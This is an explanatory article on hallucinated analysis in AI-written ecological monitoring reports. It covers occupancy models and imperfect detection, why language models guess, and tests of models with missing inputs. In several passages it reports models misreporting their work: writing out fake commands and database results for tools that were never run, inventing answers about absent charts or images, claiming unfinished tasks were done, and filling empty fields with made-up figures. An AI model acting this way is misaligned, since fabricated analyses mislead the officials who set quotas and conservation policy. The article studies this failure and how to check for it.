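# Hallucinated analysis in AI-written ecological monitoring reports

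## What a monitoring report claims and what must support it

Ecological monitoring means surveying wild species and their habitats repeatedly, by consistent methods, to learn whether populations are growing, shrinking or moving. Fisheries ministries read the resulting reports before setting catch quotas, and conservation agencies read them before adding species to threatened lists or removing them. Planning authorities read them before permitting quarries or wind farms, usually as part of an environmental impact assessment, the formal study of a project's likely effects on its surroundings. Poor data can undermine all of these decisions, and the flaws may be hard to see. According to *Divergent estimates of herd‐wide caribou calf survival*, a study of caribou monitoring, even long-running and seemingly well-designed programmes can lead to poor conservation practice.

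Large language models can now write these reports. A large language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that can also run code, open files and search while working through a task in many steps, so it can carry out the analysis it reports. Much of the help these systems give is harmless. In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) say they used ChatGPT to rephrase and shorten a draft report on sustainability research, Gemini to look for literature, and a DeepSeek model to analyse the papers they had collected. Rewording a finding does not change the evidence for it, but problems arise when the model produces the finding itself.

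Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, defines AI hallucinations as inaccurate outputs that look plausible. Monitoring needs a slightly wider definition that covers any output that reads as fact but is false or has no support in the data or sources given. For example, a model may attribute a decline to habitat loss without evidence. Even if the claim happens to be right, the official who reads it has no reason to believe it. The form that matters most here is hallucinated analysis, which is a reported result, method or inference for which nobody did the analysis, or for which the analysis left out a necessary step or does not support the conclusion.

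Advice on how much mackerel to catch in the Northeast Atlantic depends on an estimate of the size of the stock. According to *Results from the mackerel survey*, by Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, the summer survey's findings go to a working group of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which combines them with other data to estimate the stock and advise on catches. In September 2026 the estimated spawning stock was 3.2 million tonnes, just above the level below which scientists expect the fish to reproduce poorly. The advised maximum catch doubled, from 174,357 tonnes for 2026 to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, according to *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), an announcement by Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet. The advice is not binding. The fishing countries' own quotas for 2026 add up to far more than the advised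 figure, and the Norwegian institute expects a total catch of around 400,000 tonnes. But arguments over catches still start from the advice, and few of the people arguing could recompute the estimate behind it.

### The evidence chain

A monitoring report's recommendation depends on a chain of steps: survey design, observation, identification, estimation and attribution. Gonzalez, Chase and O'Connor (2023), in *A framework for the detection and attribution of biodiversity change*, describe a similar sequence that starts earlier, with a causal model, a diagram of the factors that might affect the species and how they would do so. They also insist that confidence in the final statement depends on carrying the uncertainty of each step into the next.

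The survey design must show that the chosen sites represent the area the report describes. Suppose a frog occupies 60 of every 100 ponds in a region, and each year it disappears from 10% of the occupied ponds and colonises 15% of the empty ones. It loses six ponds and gains six, so its occupancy of the region is stable. Now suppose a programme surveys only ponds with old records of the frog, all of them occupied at the start. It will find the frog in 100% of these ponds in the first year, 90% in the second and 82.5% in the third. *Seasonal Differences in Extinction and Colonization Drive Occupancy Dynamics*, a study of an imperilled amphibian, describes this bias and tests for it by letting the trend differ between historic sites and sites picked from a habitat model. If a report skips this step, readers see a steep decline without being told how the ponds were chosen.

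A survey's design also limits how small a change it can detect. In simulated surveys of ferruginous hawks, *Survey design for broad-scale, territory-based occupancy monitoring of a raptor* reports enough statistical power to detect a 10% decline after 20 years only under favourable conditions. Reasonable designs generally detected only moderate to large declines. A report may therefore call a population stable only because the survey was too small to detect a change.

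Observers must record where, when, how and for how long they looked, including the visits on which they found nothing. Without that record, a reader can mistake improved searching for a growing population. *The risks of learning* demonstrates this with simulated animals. Monitoring finds more of them as knowledge of their locations improves, and in a simple count the better searching looks like a population trend.

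Identification must establish that each record has the right species and the right site. Miller et al. (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, note that ecologists have paid more attention to animals that surveyors miss than to species that surveyors record where they are absent. In a study of pikas, small relatives of the rabbit, *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* puts the average rate of false detections from calls at 4.3%, and ignoring false detections raised the estimate of mean occupancy by 9%. The surveyors had probably mostly heard real pikas calling from outside the site. If a report omits this step, readers get a species list that looks clean but has no error rate.

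Estimation turns the records into a quantity with a stated uncertainty. For the 2026 mackerel survey, *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026) gives a coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate) of 0.17, down from 0.28 the year before, and suggests heavier sampling in areas of high abundance as a possible reason. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell a real rise from noise. The estimate must also account for animals the survey missed.

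To attribute a change to a driver, the analyst must first show that the measure has changed relative to a baseline. Gonzalez and colleagues call this step "detection", a term ecologists also use for spotting an animal. The analyst may then name a driver if the observed change fits a model that includes the driver and does not fit an otherwise identical model without it. If two possible causes rose and fell together (collinearity), the analyst may not be able to separate them using the data. When an analyst skips these steps and names a cause anyway, the only sign of it in the report is the phrase "due to".

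A recommendation adds assumptions and a decision rule, and these can change the advice as much as a change in the fish stock can. ICES (2025) revised its mackerel assessment that year, changing among other things the natural mortality rates and the youngest age it counts, and the estimated stock went up. According to PelAC's *MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026), one changed assumption about recruitment, the supply of young fish, then cut the advised catch for 2026 from 299,010 tonnes to 174,357. PelAC, a council that advises the European Commission, objects in the statement to how ICES reached its advice. It could do so because the assumption was written down. If the advice had contained only a tonnage and some confident prose, PelAC would have had no stated assumption to challenge.

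### Imperfect detection, with numbers

Surveys miss some of the animals that are present. Ecologists call this imperfect detection, and because of it raw counts understate how many animals there are. Many programmes estimate occupancy instead of counting individuals. Occupancy is the share of sites where a species is present, whether or not anyone saw it there. *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) sets out the method that most later work builds on.

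A species occupies 60 of 100 sites in two successive years, and surveyors visit every site three times each year. The probability *p* of seeing the species on any one visit to an occupied site is 0.5 in the first year and 0.3 in the second. The chance of seeing it at least once in three visits is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, or 0.875 in the first year and 0.657 in the second.

| Expected number of sites | Year 1 | Year 2 |
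|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 60 | 60 |
| Species seen on all three visits | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Species seen on two visits | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| Species seen on one visit | 22.5 | 26.5 |
| **Species seen at least once** | **52.5** | **39.4** |
| Species never seen | 47.5 | 60.6 |

The number of sites with a sighting falls by 25%, even though the species has not disappeared from any site. Surveying more sites in the same way would not correct this. With 1,000 sites, the apparent decline would still be 25%, and it would now be statistically significant.

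The middle rows of the table show that 43% of the sites with a sighting had only one in the first year, and 67% did in the second. A drop in detection would produce this shift, and MacKenzie and colleagues' model uses it to estimate occupancy separately from detection. If ψ is the probability that a site is occupied, the probability that surveyors see the species at a site only on the second of three visits is ψ(1 − *p*)*p*(1 − *p*). The probability that they never see it is ψ(1 − *p*)³ + (1 − ψ), because either the species was there and they missed it three times, or it was absent. Fitting the model means multiplying these probabilities over all the sites and finding the values of ψ and *p* that make the product largest. With the expected counts in the table, this gives an occupancy of 0.6 in both years. The estimate depends on how often the species was seen at each site, which is lost if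 the data record only "seen" or "not seen" for each site.

The corrected answer is less certain than the wrong one. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 6 sites in the first year and 11 in the second, and MacKenzie and colleagues treat these values as lower bounds. An honest writer would report that the surveys show no clear change between the two years but cannot rule out a moderate one. The model also assumes that no site changes between occupied and unoccupied during the season, that detections at different sites are independent, and that nobody records the species where it is absent. The pika calls break the last assumption. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* extends the method over several years and explains that missed animals also bias the estimated rates at which a species disappears from sites and colonises new ones.

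In field data, the correction can be large or trivial, and the raw percentage of sites where a species was detected doesn't show which. MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to volunteers' records of calling frogs and toads at Maryland wetlands in 2000. Volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, while the model's occupancy estimate was 49%. For spring peepers, a small, loud frog, the figures were 83% and 85%.

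The detection rates in the invented example are ordinary. Kellner and Swihart (2014), in *Accounting for Imperfect Detection in Ecology*, reviewed 537 articles from ten journals, sampled at ten-year intervals from 1971 to 2011. Among the articles that reported detection probabilities, 70% had at least one below 0.5, and 86% of those that tested whether detection varied found that it did. Only 23% of all the articles dealt with imperfect detection, even counting those that merely acknowledged the problem, though the share had reached 35% by 2011. Human ecologists have often left out this step too, so its absence from a report is little evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

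Statisticians disagree about how far to trust the correction. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly, in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, showed that the models give unstable results when data are sparse, including estimates that every site is occupied, and argued that ignoring detection can be better than adjusting for it. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, reran the simulations and added a second case. The species in the original case occupied 40% of sites and was fairly easy to see, while the species in the new case occupied 80% and was hard to see. With two visits per site, both cases produce sightings at roughly three sites in ten. The raw figure measures occupancy multiplied by the chance of a sighting, and without an estimate of that chance nobody can say how large the bias is. Welsh, Lindenmayer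 and Donnelly (2015), in *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, answered that missed animals are one source of error among several, and that correcting for them alone can increase the bias. This is a fair warning against expecting the model to fix every error, but it doesn't justify treating 39 sites with a sighting as 39 occupied sites.

### How the decline acquires a cause

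A language model given the two totals, 52 sites and then 39, might write in the annual report that occupancy fell by 25% between the surveys, that habitat loss caused the decline, and that the authority should restrict further clearance. But the data only show how many sites had a sighting, which is not the same as occupancy. The totals also include no measurement of habitat, so they can't support the claim about the cause or the policy based on it. Yet each claim reads like one that an ecologist might make after a year of work. Han, Varshney and colleagues (2023) describe the general pattern in *A synergistic future for AI and ecology*: machine learning can turn data into information, but it can also skip that stage and go directly to inference that it conveys as knowledge. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone may make such output persuasive, but acknowledges that this still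 needs testing.

The real explanation for a lower count may be ordinary. In the Maryland data, models that let the detection of spring peepers vary with temperature fitted far better than those that held it constant, and MacKenzie and colleagues suspected that part of the reason was the calling season tapering off as spring turned to summer. Starting visits a few weeks late could therefore lower a team's count, as could a new group of volunteers or a run of cold evenings.

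A reviewer could stop the false finding with these checks:

1. Compare the number of visits per site in the two years, along with the dates, the weather and the observers.
2. Look for an estimate of detection probability in each year. In the example, 0.5 followed by 0.3 settles the matter.
3. See whether the trend is in estimated occupancy, with its uncertainty, or in sites with a sighting.
4. Ask whether anyone measured habitat at these sites in both years.
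5. Ask whether occupancy fell further where habitat shrank than where it did not, and whether a model that includes habitat explains the data better than the same model without it.
6. Get the visit-by-visit data and the code, and see whether they produce the reported figures.

The first five need only a report that describes its own methods fully and truthfully. When a language model writes the report, its truthfulness is in question, so the sixth matters more than it would with a careful human team.

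### Five faults

The complaint that "the AI made it up" can refer to at least five faults: an invented source, a real source misdescribed, an analysis reported but not run, an analysis run with a step missing, and a conclusion stronger than its evidence. These faults need different checks. The last three are forms of hallucinated analysis.

An invented source, or fabricated reference, is a citation to a work that does not exist. Researchers have counted these in published papers, partly because a reader can check a citation against a library catalogue in a few minutes, without any ecological data.

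A reader has to open a real source and understand it to tell whether a report misdescribes it. For example, a report might cite MacKenzie and colleagues for the claim that American toads avoid ponds and lakes. The paper exists, so the citation would pass a check that only confirms the reference is real. The paper does mention a suggestion that occupancy may be lower at distinct bodies of water, but its four competing models fitted the toad data about equally well, and the researchers said they could draw no firm conclusion about habitat.

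If the results are genuine, readers can often tell from the report itself that a conclusion is stronger than its evidence. For example, the results section might give only two totals, while the conclusion states a cause for the difference between them.

If a methods section describes a comparison of raw site totals and does not mention detection, a knowledgeable reader can see that the analysis skipped a step. That reader still cannot tell how much the omission matters without the visit-level data because, as Guillera-Arroita and colleagues explain, the same raw figure fits very different true occupancies. Other omissions, such as failing to check for collinearity or mishandling a death in a survival analysis, may show only in the code.

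The remaining case is an analysis that was reported but never run. Suppose the report says that an occupancy model with temperature as a covariate gave an estimate of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.05. Occasionally the report itself shows that such a claim is wrong. For example, the basic model cannot estimate occupancy and detection separately from one visit per site, so a report that describes single visits and gives both estimates contradicts itself. But if the invented numbers are plausible, even an expert in ecology cannot detect the fault from the text. The reader needs the execution record, which shows the code the agent ran, the files it opened and the results it got. Without that record, someone must rerun the analysis on the original data. A matching result would support the figure whatever its origin, while a different result would show that the figure is unsupported but not whether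 the agent ran a different analysis or none.

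## Why language models fill gaps in the evidence

A language model can report an analysis that nobody ran, even if nobody asked it to deceive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false output to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, which statistically leads to falsehoods even if every sentence in the text is true. Later training to improve the model's answers removes some of these falsehoods, but most of the tests that developers compete on give full marks for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance.

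The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Recognising a true statement and writing one

Kalai and colleagues start from a task that is simpler than writing, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. They prove that a pretrained model that would sort badly must also write errors. Their sorter uses the probability that the language model gives to each statement. If there are *E* plausible errors, the sorter accepts every statement with a probability above 1/*E* and rejects the rest. Half of the test material consists of valid statements from the training distribution, and half consists of random errors. If the sorter misjudges a share *m* of this material, the share of errors in the model's own writing is at least

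2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, which is often tiny compared with *E*. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their frequency in the training distribution.

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead to writing mistakes. Each error that the sorter accepts has a probability above 1/*E*, so if the sorter accepts a tenth of all errors, the model writes errors at least a tenth of the time. When the sorter rejects true statements, a calibrated model gives the rejected statements, taken together, as much probability as they have in the training distribution. But the true ones among them are few, and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so most of that probability must fall on errors.

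Suppose a model must state the number of sites, out of 100, where surveyors saw a species last year, and its training data contains nothing relevant to the answer. There are 101 possible totals, from 0 to 100, and 100 of them are wrong. A calibrated model that always gives a number assigns each total a probability of 1/101. This is just under the threshold of 1/100, so the sorter rejects every total, including the true one, and misclassifies half of the test material. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99%, which agrees with the direct calculation of 100 wrong totals out of 101.

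A model could avoid the result by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would imitate the text badly, which pretraining penalizes. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small, because further training would scale the accepted probabilities up or down if that fit the text better.

### Facts that appear once

Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but no such pattern can tell it a person's birthday. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

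The reasoning comes from an estimator that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a moth trap catches 100 moths, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next moth belongs to a species not yet caught is 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how often the model will encounter a fact that is absent from that data. Most people's birthdays, for example, may appear only in an obituary, whereas Einstein's appears in many documents.

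Kalai and colleagues did not study ecological facts, so applying their finding about birthdays to wildlife is an inference. Many documents describe the house sparrow's diet. The number of ponds in one valley where volunteers heard a rare toad may appear in only one consultant's report, and this year's count appears nowhere until someone publishes it. A model that answers from memory should therefore make more errors about rare species and poorly studied sites than about common species and famous reserves, and the same pressure could lead it to invent a species name. The comparison is imperfect because ecological facts, unlike birthdays, follow patterns. A model can learn that toads need water to breed, which will improve some of its guesses but also make a wrong figure for a particular valley look more reasonable than a wrong birthday does.

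### What the scoring rewards

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's main tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so abstaining is better.

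| Chance that the guess is right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

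The
 way a test treats wrong answers can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, without web access, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined about half. If correct answers earn one point and wrong answers lose nothing, the older model leads by 24 points to 22 per hundred questions. If each wrong answer loses one point, the older model scores −51 and the newer one −4.

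A report template can create the same incentive. Suppose a template has ten boxes, the data support six of them, and the model has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other four correctly. A reviewer who counts only correct entries would give a form with four guesses 6.4 points on average, and a form with four blanks 6. If the reviewer also subtracted a point for each wrong entry, the form with guesses would average 2.8. Few agencies score reports this way, but a reviewer who sends back incomplete forms and cannot check the complete ones creates much the same incentive to guess.

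### The form of a report without its content

Thousands of monitoring reports describe the survey method, then give an estimate with an interval, then discuss habitat and climate. A language model can learn this sequence from text alone, much as it learns spelling. But the estimate for a particular site in a particular year is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday, and has to come from the data.

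Published text also tends to leave out the work behind a result. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, collected 338 articles based on public datasets and found that such articles rarely give the code or describe the choices made in cleaning and testing the data. In one of their examples, an article reports a correlation of −0.1259 between the budgets and ratings of low-budget horror films without defining "low-budget". The figure depends on a cut-off of $1 million, which the researchers' system had to find by trial and error. The system produced working code for only 59% of the 2,398 findings it extracted. In most of the failures, either the finding did not follow from the data or the data had changed since publication. A model trained on such articles sees many finished results and few of the steps that led to them, so it very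 likely learns to write results more fluently than it does the analysis.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The questions evidently contained hints, so the result partly reflects a flaw in the test. But it also means that neither a correct answer nor a convincing explanation proves that a model used the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a test of whether models report objects that are not in a picture. Deleting three quarters of the image data lowered the accuracy of two small open models by only about 3%.

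### Tests with the input removed

The most direct way to test whether a model fills gaps is to ask it about something missing. OpenAI took questions about scientific charts from the CharXiv benchmark, deleted the charts, and measured how often models answered anyway. In another test, models had to search the web with a browsing tool that returned only errors.

| Model | Card published | Chart missing | Browsing tool broken |
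|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 87% | 61% |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 9% | 11% |
| gpt-5.1-thinking | December 2025 | 34% | 9% |
| gpt-5.2-thinking | December 2025 | 54% or 89% | 9% |

The drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking followed deliberate training. OpenAI gave the newer model tasks it could not complete, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The test closely resembles this training, so the 9% figure may not hold for other kinds of gaps.

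The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two figures for gpt-5.2-thinking. The model answered 89% of the questions about missing charts when the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as allowing only an integer, and 54% when the rules were looser. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing the required format over abstaining. That accounts for the gap between the two figures, but not for the rise under looser rules from 34% in the previous model. The two cards also word the measure differently, so comparisons between them are rough. The strict condition is more worrying for monitoring because a database field for "number of occupied sites" also accepts only an integer.

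Asadi and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026, with questions in 20 categories and no images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models described the absent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions like those evaluators commonly use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. A model can also describe an image that failed to upload. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, and it named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result. A model writing about missing wildlife data might similarly tend to report declines, though this is speculation.

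Models differ widely in how often they invent an answer when the evidence is missing. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open-weight models blank images. The Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. In two older model families, the larger version was more likely to detect that the image was blank and still invent an answer. In the Llama 3.2 family, this rate was 34% for the smaller model and 48% for the larger one.

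Tests with missing files and tools come closer to the problem of reporting an analysis that nobody ran. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that required unavailable tools, such as code execution or a database query. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything in only 26% of them, and earlier models often wrote out fake commands and results as if a database had responded. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 85% of them, and in 94% of another 500 prompts that had missing attachments or unfilled placeholders.

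Real inputs often degrade without disappearing. Mousist (2026), in *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, built a small model that estimates land cover from thermal satellite images, then added stripes to the images like those a faulty sensor might produce. The model still returned complete estimates for almost every image, but its average error for ice and snow rose from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points. A monitor that compared the model's answers across six wordings of the same request caught this failure, but it raised no alarm when the error for clouds rose from 12.8 to 15.0 points. This was a specialised model that had to fill in a fixed format, so its error rates are weak evidence about general-purpose systems. But habitat monitoring often uses land-cover estimates, and a table of them would look the same whether or not the sensor was working.

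### Objections

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. They note that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error. Their proof covers only pretrained models, and later training can change the behaviour, as the gpt-5-thinking and Qwen3-VL results show. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper, recommends training that rewards right answers, penalises errors, and neither rewards nor penalises expressions of uncertainty. The theory therefore gives no reason to think the problem is permanent, although the setback with gpt-5.2-thinking suggests that developers have to retest for it with each release.

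Tools can reduce a model's need to guess, but they can't supply missing field data. OpenAI reports that, with browsing, fewer than 1% of gpt-5.2-thinking's factual claims were wrong in five subject areas. None of the five was ecology, but searching the web or retrieving from a chosen set of documents should also help with published facts about a species. An agent can also run the occupancy model itself if it has the visit records. If nobody kept those records, the only honest output is a statement that the analysis is impossible.

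Newer models do better on the whole, but unevenly. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, its September 2026 model, on questions in 41 subjects without web access. It gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones. Simulated sessions tested for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task that was not done, and it improved on Sonnet 5 in seven of them. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall but 15th in a measure of how often models decline instead of answering wrongly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when health information might be missing. Greater knowledge leaves a model with fewer gaps, but does not necessarily make it better at admitting those that remain.

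### What the theory cannot predict

The theory does not give an error rate for any particular monitoring task. The full version of the result about facts seen once sets a minimum error rate by subtracting several terms from the share of such facts. One term is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples about amphibian surveys, this term is 0.90, so the minimum would be below zero even if half of those facts appeared only once. For 10 million examples the term shrinks to 0.04, but a set that large would cover many subjects, and the result would describe the average over all of them. Another term is 2/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question, such as whether an otter uses a river, has only one wrong answer, so this term is 2 and the minimum is again below zero.

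The tests with missing inputs cannot fill this gap because they remove a whole chart or file. A monitoring dataset more often lacks one thing, such as the visits on which surveyors saw nothing. A table that lists 52 sites and then 39 looks complete without those visits, so a model that reliably notices a missing attachment may still not notice that the table has no information about detection.

The definitions of error used in this research also don't fit monitoring reports. In an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which *Innovation* (2026) analyses, a statement is a fact only if it belongs to the distribution of documents behind the training data. By that definition, a correct total from a new survey could count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper can use truth as its standard instead, but then a lucky guess counts as valid, even though in a monitoring report it is still a hallucinated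 analysis.

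## Tests of what models know about species and landscapes

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, how much they knew about each of 200 made-up bacteria. A model could answer "limited", "moderate", "extensive" or "NA", and the prompt told it to answer "NA" if the name did not belong to a real or recognised species. Any claim of knowledge was therefore wrong. The models correctly rejected the name in 7,526 of the 11,399 answers, but claimed some knowledge of the bacterium in 3,835 (33.6%).

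The names came in four groups of 50. One group used pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and another used invented Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*. The third joined a real genus to an invented species name (*Mycobacterium ferrum*), and the fourth joined an invented genus to a real species name (*Temporibacter coli*). These half-real names are the most relevant to monitoring, because a misspelt or outdated entry in a species list often has one correct half.

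The models rated their knowledge of the bacteria but did not describe them, so 33.6% is not the rate at which they invent traits. A model that claims "moderate" knowledge of *Temporibacter coli* has missed the easiest opportunity to admit ignorance, but it might still decline to say what shape the bacterium is.

### What the spread means for choosing a model

The average rate of false claims, one third, is a poor guide to any particular model, because rates ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. If a species list contained 40 mistaken names of this kind, gpt-5-nano would probably accept none and the Llama model about 37.

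Larger and newer models generally did better, but size did not reliably predict performance. The small gpt-5-nano beat gpt-5, which had a rate of 2.5%, while GPT-4o, a large and widely used model, did only moderately well. The openly available gpt-oss-120b was among the best. Prompt wording also mattered for weak models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 98% of the invented names with the shortest prompt and 74% with the longest.

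A low error rate on invented names can also reflect excessive caution, since a model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score. When Münch and colleagues asked 22 models about 3,884 real species, gpt-5-nano and gpt-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the others. An agency choosing a model should therefore test it on both invented names and obscure real ones from the group it monitors, and count both made-up answers about the invented species and "NA" answers about the real ones.

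Models can also recognise a species' name without knowing its traits. In a test covering 3,876 real species, 31 models averaged 89.8% balanced accuracy on whether a species forms spores but only 53.0% on whether it forms biofilms, and no model was best at everything. Balanced accuracy weights each possible answer equally, so guessing on a yes-or-no trait would score about 50%.

The models' ratings of their own knowledge somewhat predicted their accuracy. Balanced accuracy averaged 72.6% for species on which a model rated its knowledge "limited" and 79.7% where it chose "extensive". The researchers used the "extensive" cases to fill gaps in their database and checked a sample with an AI agent that searched the literature. The literature supported 21 of the 26 entries with a clear result (81%).

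### Ranges, threats and Red List status

In *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (2026; preprint 2025), Dorm, Millard and colleagues tested what Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o know about animals against expert datasets. They asked the models whether species occur in given places, where their ranges lie, which birds are critically endangered, what threatens those birds, and what traits birds and mammals have. On presence, the models were about 20 percentage points more accurate than simple baselines. Their range maps were much weaker, and they classified threats only around 10 points better than random guessing. A model may therefore place a species in the right country but be unreliable about which valleys it lives in or why it is declining.

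*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) reports a much larger test, run in August 2025. The Red List, kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, sorts species into categories of extinction risk using criteria such as rate of decline and range size. Uryu turned web search off and asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B about 21,955 species assessed in 2022 and 2023.

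| Task | Average of five models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, by multiple choice | 94.9% | GPT-4.1, 98.2% |
| Threats, with partial credit | 46.4% | Claude Sonnet 4, 47.5% |
| Countries where the species lives, with partial credit | 45.6% | GPT-4.1, 53.4% |
| Red List category | 27.2% | GPT-4.1, 42.8% |

Always naming the most common category would have scored 32.2% on the last task. On average, the models scored below this baseline, although Uryu writes that they exceeded it. Only GPT-4.1 is reported here as beating it. Wrong answers were usually about one category away from the correct one. A common error was calling an endangered species "vulnerable", which would look reasonable in a report but understate the risk.

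Uryu interprets the gap between the models' performance on classification and on Red List status as a failure of reasoning that is probably built into their architecture. The study's design cannot establish this, because the models worked from memory, without the population and range figures that assessors use to apply the criteria, and so had little to reason from. They also chose the classification from a list of options, which is easier than recalling it. It is safer to conclude that these models often failed to remember publicly available Red List categories.

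Some of the finer scores also conflict with one another. Uryu reports that 90.3% of answers about threats included at least one correct threat, but that average precision, the share of named threats that were correct, was 4.2%. With only 12 threat categories, an answer with one correct threat has a precision of at least 1 in 12, so the average could not be below 7.5%. The country scores have a similar problem. About 20% of answers matched the reference list exactly, which alone would account for almost all of the reported average recall of 20.5%. The other answers would then have contained hardly any correct countries, which does not fit the 45.6% for partial credit. The claim that 77% of the countries named were wrong therefore needs rechecking.

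The differences between groups of species mostly fit the expectation that models do worse where less text exists. The models gave the right Red List category for 50.8% of mammals, 33.5% of amphibians and 19.3% of plants. For countries, they scored 53.5% for vertebrates and 16.7% for fungi. But they scored higher on countries for amphibians (59.2%) than for mammals (51%). Uryu suggests that amphibians' smaller ranges are easier to learn.

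### Right trends with invented details

A model can also reach a sound general conclusion when some of its details are invented. *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection* (Wyckhuys, 2025) tested DeepSeek with web access and the free version of ChatGPT without it on nine major pests, weeds and plant diseases. Both models fabricated references or biological control agents, the living enemies that farmers use against a pest. They also described implausible ecological interactions, confused old and new scientific names, and left out important agents. Yet both correctly described the broad trends in how well treatments work.

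Reviewers often check whether a report's summary agrees with the field's general view, but this check can miss errors in the details. An entomologist who agrees with the summary may approve a table that lists a parasitic wasp that does not exist, which is a problem for a farmer who needs the name of a particular wasp.

DeepSeek drew on 4.8 to 49.7 times as much literature as ChatGPT and reported 1.6 to 2.4 times as many agents or treatments. Web access probably explains part of this difference, but the comparison does not show how much because the two models also differ in other ways. DeepSeek still invented information even with web access.

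### Extracting data from documents

A model should make up less when it is given the source document. In an early test, reported in *Testing the reliability of an AI-based large language model*, Gougherty and Clipp (2024) gave 100 short reports of tree diseases on new hosts or in new places to Google's text-bison-001. The model filled in a table in about 5 minutes, and a human reviewer took 268 minutes to fill in the same table. The model matched the reviewer on 98.1% of pathogens, 91.7% of hosts and all the countries it identified.

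The model's accuracy on disease incidence, the percentage of trees infected, was 23.8%. When a report gave a figure, the model got it right in 25 of 26 cases. When a report gave none, the prompt told the model to write "NA", but it did so in only 10 of 105 cases and supplied a figure in the other 95. It entered 100% for 53 of the reports. A map of tree disease based on this table would have shown severe outbreaks in places where the reports gave no infection rate.

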